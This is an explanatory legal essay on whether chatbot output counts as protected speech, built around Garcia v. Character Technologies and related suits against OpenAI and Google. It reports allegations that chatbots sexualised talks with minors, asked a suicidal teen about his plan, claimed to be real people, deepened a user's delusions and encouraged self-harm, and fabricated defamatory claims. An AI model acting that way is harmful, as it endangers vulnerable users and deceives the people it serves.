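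Other critics of the order disagree with Calvert about leaving the developers out. FIRE argues that a court cannot ask whether an act is expressive without considering the person who performs it, which here means the developer. Goldman thinks the company caused some of its own trouble by arguing from listeners' rights, which gave up some of its strongest arguments. He compares this approach to speaking in the passive voice, because it asserts the listener's right to content without naming who creates it. He is also uncomfortable celebrating a right to receive content when the listener was allegedly addicted to it and used it for self-harm.

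Calvert had hoped this strategy would let the court "dodge" the question of who was speaking, but it did not. Conway accepted the users' right, asked whether there was any speech for them to receive, and then turned to Barrett's concurrence to look for a human speaker. Calvert can fairly call that last step a mistake. But the company had not explained why the words were speech regardless of who produced them, except through comparisons that Conway found inadequate.

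Calvert returned to the Barrett passage in August 2026, when discussing a dispute over a California law that generally requires parental consent before platforms show minors personalized feeds. Judge Edward Davila had let the state enforce the law. Swift (2026) reported in *Google, TikTok, Meta lose bid to block California 'addictive feed' law* that Davila thought the platforms were "merely relying on predictive modelling" and made no decisions about what would be interesting. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, calls this an arguably narrow reading of *Moody*.

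In that column, Calvert quotes Barrett's question alongside a footnote by Justice Elena Kagan, rather than dismissing it as one justice's speculation. Kagan wrote for the majority that the Court was not dealing with feeds that "respond solely to how users act online." The majority had therefore also set aside part of what Barrett asked about, though not the part about AI tools, which somewhat weakens Calvert's "solo" complaint of June 2025.

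In the California dispute, Calvert says that a platform seems to make an editorial choice when its programmers decide to build an algorithm that feeds users what should interest them. He does not extend this to chatbots. If he did, he would have a direct reply to Barrett, but it would rest on the developer-speech theory that he set aside in 2025. It would also face the same difficulty as FIRE's argument, because deciding to build a system that gives people what they want is very different from deciding what the system will say. The platforms have appealed Davila's ruling to the Ninth Circuit.

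### Whether *Brown* was enough

Calvert finds it puzzling that Conway cited *Brown* but did not rely on it. She quoted the Supreme Court's list of the features through which games communicate ideas, and its conclusion that this "suffices" for First Amendment protection, but did not say which of those features was missing. Character.AI offers characters, dialogue and interaction, and Sewell mostly talked with characters from *Game of Thrones*. FIRE considers the resemblance self-evident. It argues that nobody would doubt that the First Amendment applies to choose-your-own-adventure fan fiction set in that world, or to a conversation with an impersonator dressed as one of its characters.

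Perhaps Conway thought the missing element was a human author, which would explain why she turned to Barrett. Calvert is right that she left a good argument unanswered, but he goes too far in treating *Brown* as settling the matter. People had made the games in that case, so the Court took human authorship for granted and had no reason to discuss whether speech requires it.

Goldman sees no need for an analogy, because stringing words together is "literally the definition of 'speech.'" That is true in ordinary English, but constitutional law does not always follow ordinary usage. For example, rival companies use words to agree to fix prices, and courts punish them without a free-speech analysis.

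### The effect on AI development

Calvert's remaining objection is about policy. He predicts that if Conway later ruled that chatbot output is not speech, and other courts followed her, developers would be deterred and "millions" of users would lose out. Goldman and NetChoice make similar forecasts. Calvert's column gives no evidence of how large the effect would be. Even a large effect would not make the output speech, since product liability also imposes costs on carmakers, whose products are not speech. Deterrence is a First Amendment problem only if it deters speech, and whether chatbot output is speech is the point in dispute.

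FIRE's argument from consequences bears more directly on the law. It asks whether, if AI output were not speech, the government could make AI systems leave the Tuskegee Airmen, Black American pilots of the Second World War, out of their answers to a student. It also asks whether incumbents could stop challengers from using AI to write campaign material. Such laws would conflict with the purposes of the First Amendment no matter how the text was produced. These examples are good reasons to reject a blanket rule that AI output is never speech, though Conway had not adopted one.

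### The attempt at an early appeal

A defendant that fails to get a federal suit dismissed has no automatic right to appeal immediately, as FIRE's case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, explains. The trial judge can permit an immediate appeal on a controlling and debatable question of law if the answer might significantly speed up the case. Character Technologies asked for that permission in June 2025. The company still relied on its users' right to receive information, according to the legal news service MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights in US free-speech case* (2025).

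FIRE offered a brief in support, as did CDT with EFF, and NetChoice with Chamber of Progress, another industry group. FIRE argued that whether a language model's output is speech is a "pure, abstract" question of law, and warned that early rulings on new technology tend to last. It cited *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), in which a federal appeals court broadly interpreted Section 230, the law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. Hundreds of courts then adopted that interpretation. FIRE likes the result in *Zeran*, but the example also supports waiting, because an early appeals ruling on chatbots could be just as hard to undo, and the judges would have made it without any evidence about how the system worked.

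Garcia's side opposed the request. It conceded that the speech questions might be "controversial, important, or potentially influential for courts" (Mealey's *Family: AI Output Speech Questions Interesting, But Not Appeal Worthy*, 2025), but argued that answering them would do little to move the suit along. Conway rejected four friend-of-the-court briefs as unhelpful (Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification*, 2025), and in July she denied the request to appeal.

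The judge gave two reasons for denying an immediate appeal, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025). The first was that the suit would continue even if the company won on appeal, and the second was that the Eleventh Circuit would have to analyze Garcia's factual allegations to review the order. The first is plausible because some of Garcia's complaints, such as the missing age checks, do not depend on what the characters said. The second conflicts with FIRE's view that the question is purely legal, and it makes sense only if First Amendment coverage depends partly on how a particular chatbot works.

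Conway never returned to the question. The parties told her on January 7, 2026 that they had settled, according to the *Order* (2026) that the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued in a later dispute over lawyers' fees. The court closed the case before any appeals court had reviewed her reasoning.

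## What protection would mean for lawsuits over chatbot harm

Because *Garcia* settled, other courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's words are speech, probably in suits against OpenAI. If they find the output protected, most claims will probably depend on the incitement test, as Calvert acknowledged in February 2026. He had already applied that test to Garcia's suit in November 2024, three weeks after she filed it.

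### The incitement test in a suit over a suicide

The test comes from *Brandenburg*, a criminal case about a Ku Klux Klan leader's speech at a rally. Calvert cites two later cases in which courts applied it to suits over deaths, and the plaintiffs lost both. In *McCollum v. CBS*, a family blamed a young man's suicide on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution." In *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine*, a minor died after reading an article about a dangerous sexual practice.

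Calvert expected Garcia to have trouble with both parts of the test. Speech must be "directed" to producing the harm, and he reads "directed" as "intended," so she would have to prove that the defendants specifically meant her son to kill himself. He calls that highly unlikely. She would also have to prove that using Character.AI was likely to result in suicide. He suggests the defendants might answer that thousands of minors apparently used the app and only one had killed himself.

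Garcia could have replied that a chatbot is more dangerous than a song because it interacts with the user. Calvert answers that the Supreme Court rejected the interactivity argument in *Brown*. But the *McCollum* court did give weight to interaction, pointing out that Osbourne had recorded the song years earlier and had not urged particular listeners on in real time. That distinguished him from the radio station in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), whose contest sent teenagers racing across Los Angeles to find a disc jockey. Two of them forced a motorist off the road, and the California Supreme Court upheld damages for his death despite the station's First Amendment defense. In this respect, a chatbot answering one teenager's messages is more like the radio station than Osbourne's song.

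The need to prove intent is a bigger obstacle for plaintiffs, and it exposes a problem in Calvert's position. A court can consider users' right to receive speech without asking who is speaking, but it can't apply the incitement exception that way, because somebody has to have intended the harm. A jury could infer intent from the messages of a man who spent months coaxing a teenager toward suicide. If a chatbot generated the same messages, the plaintiff would probably lose, because nobody at the company chose them. Machine speech would be harder to sue over than the same words from a person. Plaintiffs can rarely prove intent against a magazine either, but an editor has read the article before printing it.

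The test also refers to "lawless action," and suicide is generally not a crime in the United States, so read literally, the test would defeat every claim of this kind. Courts could use another exception, which Calvert knows from his work on Michelle Carter. Massachusetts's highest court upheld her conviction in 2019 by treating her words as speech integral to a crime that required recklessness, not an intent to kill. A plaintiff suing a chatbot company would still need to identify a crime and someone who was reckless, but recklessness is more plausible than a company intending its customer's death.

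### Whether the harm was likely

The suggestion that only one minor had died is now out of date. By July 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft faced about two dozen suits over self-harm and other injuries, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes three further claims against Character.AI, in which families of girls aged 12 to 14 allege sexual content and a design that fosters emotional dependency.

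These numbers don't show that a typical user is likely to be harmed. The suits contain allegations, many do not involve a death, and most concern ChatGPT, which has far more users than Character.AI. Even Character.AI had more than 10 million downloads by November 2024, according to Garcia's complaint, and dozens of deaths would be a very small fraction of that number.

But the relevant question is how likely the chatbot's words were to lead to Sewell's death, not a typical user's. He was 14 and had diagnoses of anxiety and a mood disorder, and a character had allegedly asked him whether he had a plan for suicide. It made sense to ask how readers in general would react to the *Hustler* article because they all saw the same text, but only Sewell had these conversations. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a similar claim from an adult, who alleges that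 he shared his delusions with ChatGPT and that it drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

The suit over Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, shows how evidence about one user can help either side. Calvert reports that OpenAI, in its answer to the suit, cited Raine's preexisting problems and said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis lines and trusted people more than 100 times. Those referrals are evidence that the safeguards worked to some degree, but also that the system detected signs of danger more than 100 times and the conversations continued.

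A user's known vulnerability makes harm more foreseeable, which matters a great deal in a negligence suit, but it does not prove that a company intended the harm. Calvert can therefore drop the argument about a single death and still conclude that plaintiffs would usually fail the incitement test.

### Suing over the design

Garcia tried to avoid the First Amendment by suing over Character.AI as a defective product. The company replied that Character.AI was a service, so product liability law didn't apply. Calvert counts this dispute among the questions the settlement left unresolved.

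In her 2025 order for the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Judge Conway separated claims about ideas from claims about how the software worked. Courts generally do not treat words or ideas as products. In one case she cited, a mother alleged that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, and the court rejected her product claim because the harm came from the game's ideas. Software that delivers words can still be a product. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a plaintiff hit by a Lyft driver blamed the app for distracting the driver. A Florida trial court treated the app as a product because the complaint concerned how it worked rather than any idea it expressed.

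Conway applied the same distinction to Character.AI. She held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." Her holding covered claims about design flaws such as the missing age checks, but not claims about what the characters said.

Conway connected the design to Sewell's death by reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects." That connection is weak. An age check, for example, would have kept him out only if the company had also raised its minimum age, since the app's rating already allowed 12-year-olds. The obvious reason to raise it would be what the characters might say to a child, so the argument would still depend on content.

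Calvert calls Character.AI a "speech-based product" and compares it to the song and the magazine article. His colleague Lyons argues against the design theory more fully in a March 2026 column for AEI. Lyons thinks that the alleged harm "flows entirely from what the chatbot said" and that calling the words a design flaw changes nothing. He relies on *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), in which the Supreme Court protected people who had picketed a military funeral with anti-gay signs. The family had sued for emotional distress. The rule they sued under did not mention speech, but a jury could not apply it without judging what the signs said.

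Lyons is probably right about the death. If the characters had talked only about homework, it is hard to see how a missing age check would have caused it. But "entirely" goes too far for the rest of the suit. Garcia also alleges that the app made her son dependent on it, and features such as the dots that imitate someone typing could contribute to that whatever the conversation was about. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, makes a similar argument about social media feeds, calling the decision to add features that maximize engagement "content-agnostic." The argument is harder to make for a chatbot, because people keep talking to it largely because of what it says.

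Lyons thinks protection would still leave room for some regulation beyond the usual exceptions, such as defamation and threats. Privacy rules, disclosure requirements and content-neutral age verification would usually face intermediate scrutiny, which a well-designed law can survive. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), for instance, the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned the app unless Chinese control of it ended, because the government had an interest in protecting Americans' data. But Lyons expects courts to strike down laws against particular messages, including chatbot messages that promote self-harm or anorexia.

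Neither Calvert nor Lyons goes through Garcia's complaints one by one. The last column below is an inference about how each complaint would fare under Lyons's framework.

| Garcia's complaint | Under Conway's order | If the output is protected speech |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual conversations and remarks about suicide | No product claim over the ideas; negligence claims continue | Fails unless an exception such as incitement or obscenity applies |
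| No age checks or reporting tools | Product claim continues | Could survive if a court finds the complaint neutral about content, which Lyons doubts |
| Characters' human mannerisms | Product claim continues | Weak where the mannerisms are words, stronger for features such as the typing dots |
| No warning of the dangers | Claim continues | Could survive, since disclosure rules often face a milder test |
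| Characters that insisted they were real people | Deceptive-practices claim continues | Could survive if aimed at how the company presented its product |

Plaintiffs could still lose even if a court ruled that chatbot output is not speech. Conway dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress on grounds unrelated to the First Amendment. Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact for such a claim, and the alleged conduct was aimed at Garcia's son, Sewell, when she was not present. Plaintiffs must also prove causation, which Calvert expects to be difficult because many factors contribute to a suicide.

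### Libel and the missing state of mind

Courts already hold people liable for speech in libel cases, within First Amendment limits. Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, brought the first American libel suit against an AI developer over a claim that a chatbot made up. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a firearms website, gave ChatGPT a link to a legal complaint and asked for a summary. ChatGPT first responded that it could not open the link, but after further attempts it produced a summary falsely stating that the complaint accused Walters of embezzlement.

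OpenAI asked the Georgia court to rule in its favor without a trial. Before the court decided, Calvert (2025) worried in *Suing OpenAI for ChatGPT-Produced Defamation* about what would follow if the company won. As a public figure, Walters had to prove actual malice, which depends on what the publisher knew or suspected. A chatbot has no state of mind in that sense, and nobody at OpenAI had seen the sentence before Riehl did. On that reasoning, Calvert wrote, public figures could never win unless OpenAI's officials had already heard about a specific falsehood and done nothing. He asked whether the 60-year-old actual malice standard needed adjusting, because a company that escapes liability has less reason to improve its product.

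Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on two main grounds:

- **Warnings.** OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not read the link. A reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the summary as fact. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, a law firm's account of the case, Riehl doubted the answer at first and confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false.
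- **Fault.** Walters could not show negligence, because OpenAI had taken reasonable care to reduce errors. He could not show actual malice either, because he had no evidence that anyone there had reason to think this particular output was probably false.

By June, Calvert was satisfied with the outcome. In AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), he argued that the ruling encourages AI companies to warn users and reduce errors, and encourages journalists to check what a chatbot tells them. That is a fair reading of the negligence ground, because OpenAI won partly by showing the care it had taken. The other grounds give companies less reason to reduce errors. If warnings are enough to defeat a claim, a company can add them and do nothing more, and if no employee sees the output, the actual malice standard protects the company however careless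 it was. Calvert does not return in the June column to whether the standard should be adjusted.

The doubt Calvert raised in January about the libel rule also applies to the incitement test. Both make liability depend on a state of mind that usually nobody has when a machine produces the speech. He considered changing the rule for libel, where the injury is to a reputation, but his columns on suicide suits treat the incitement test as fixed.

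Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is trying an unusual way around the actual-malice problem. He alleges that Google's AI generated false claims that he had committed sexual assault and other crimes and, citing the chatbot's own output, that Google deliberately biased it against him. In July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court let the suit proceed, according to Claims Journal (2026). Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not reject it before the parties exchanged evidence, because it was possible that an AI tool could examine its own programming.

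One response that Starbuck quotes refers to "a specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information" about him (ABA Journal, *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*). A model generates statements about itself the same way it generates everything else, so this could be another fabrication. Google blames most of the false statements on errors by an older model that it says it addressed in 2023. The ruling is also a weak precedent for other states because Delaware's pleading rules are unusually permissive (Volokh and Bambauer, *Can AI Libel You?*). Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) describes Starbuck's theory of actual malice as "sensational."

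### Reducing risks before release

Calvert wants companies to address safety, not just rely on the First Amendment. In the November 2024 column, he advised them to assess risks thoroughly and reduce them before releasing a chatbot, particularly one that minors will use. Character Technologies had announced a pop-up that directs users to a suicide-prevention line and had hired a head of trust and safety and a head of content policy. Calvert called these steps laudable but noted that they came too late for Sewell. In February 2026, he repeated that chatbot makers should reduce risks, since more lawsuits were coming.

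The threat of liability is one of the main reasons a company would follow this sensible advice. If courts accept Calvert's view of the First Amendment, that threat shrinks, and companies would have to act out of conscience, concern for their reputation or fear of regulators. He recognized this difficulty when he wrote about libel in January 2025. Lawsuits would still give companies some incentive, because a company would have to pay to defend itself and could not be sure of winning until higher courts had ruled.

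### The settlement and the suits still open

The agreement in *Garcia* covers Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The same defendants settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The *Garcia* agreement was "in principle" when it became public in January 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. The court gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Public reports do not confirm that the parties signed final papers, but their later dispute in court was over lawyers' fees.

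At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated *Raine* with other suits against OpenAI, 13 in all, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported. The coordinated proceeding's official name, Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), uses the plaintiffs' preferred label but does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. The National Law Review expects that courts hearing these cases will have to address the First Amendment question that Conway left open.

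In a separate federal suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide, Judge Seeborg refused to make the plaintiffs wait for the California proceeding. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* quotes his reasoning that failure to warn depends on which risks a company knew about, and that the risk of users harming others may differ from the risk of their harming themselves. Because a failure-to-warn claim depends mainly on what the company knew and disclosed, it depends less on what the chatbot said.

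States have also begun to sue. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, the first chatbot-harm suit by a state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of concealing serious risks while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children. The suit's ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026).

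The deception counts can succeed even if ChatGPT's output is speech, because they target what OpenAI told its customers. Florida's later request raises a more serious free-speech problem. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the state asked for a temporary injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. If the output is speech, the ban on minors would restrict their right to receive all of it, homework help as well as anything dangerous. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) writes that the suit cannot be ignored, "win or lose," and thinks it likely offers other plaintiffs a "playbook" and shows lawmakers which alleged problems might deserve legislation.

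The First Amendment is already in dispute in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of them, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026, with claims including negligence, defective design and failure to warn. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, she alleges that the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest, and that OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone that police might need to investigate. Ikner has pleaded not guilty. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) replies that ChatGPT seems to have given neutral information in answer to questions that did not obviously reveal an intent to kill.

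If those answers are protected speech, Joshi could hardly satisfy the incitement test, because telling someone when a building is busy does not advocate anything. Her complaint about the missing alert, however, concerns what OpenAI did with the messages Ikner typed. A user's right to read ChatGPT's replies has little bearing on whether the company should have reported Ikner, so the design theory is easier to separate from the chatbot's words here than it was in *Garcia*.

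OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect the company from the suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. If it accepts OpenAI's arguments about knowledge and duty, it could dismiss the suit without deciding whether ChatGPT's answers are speech.
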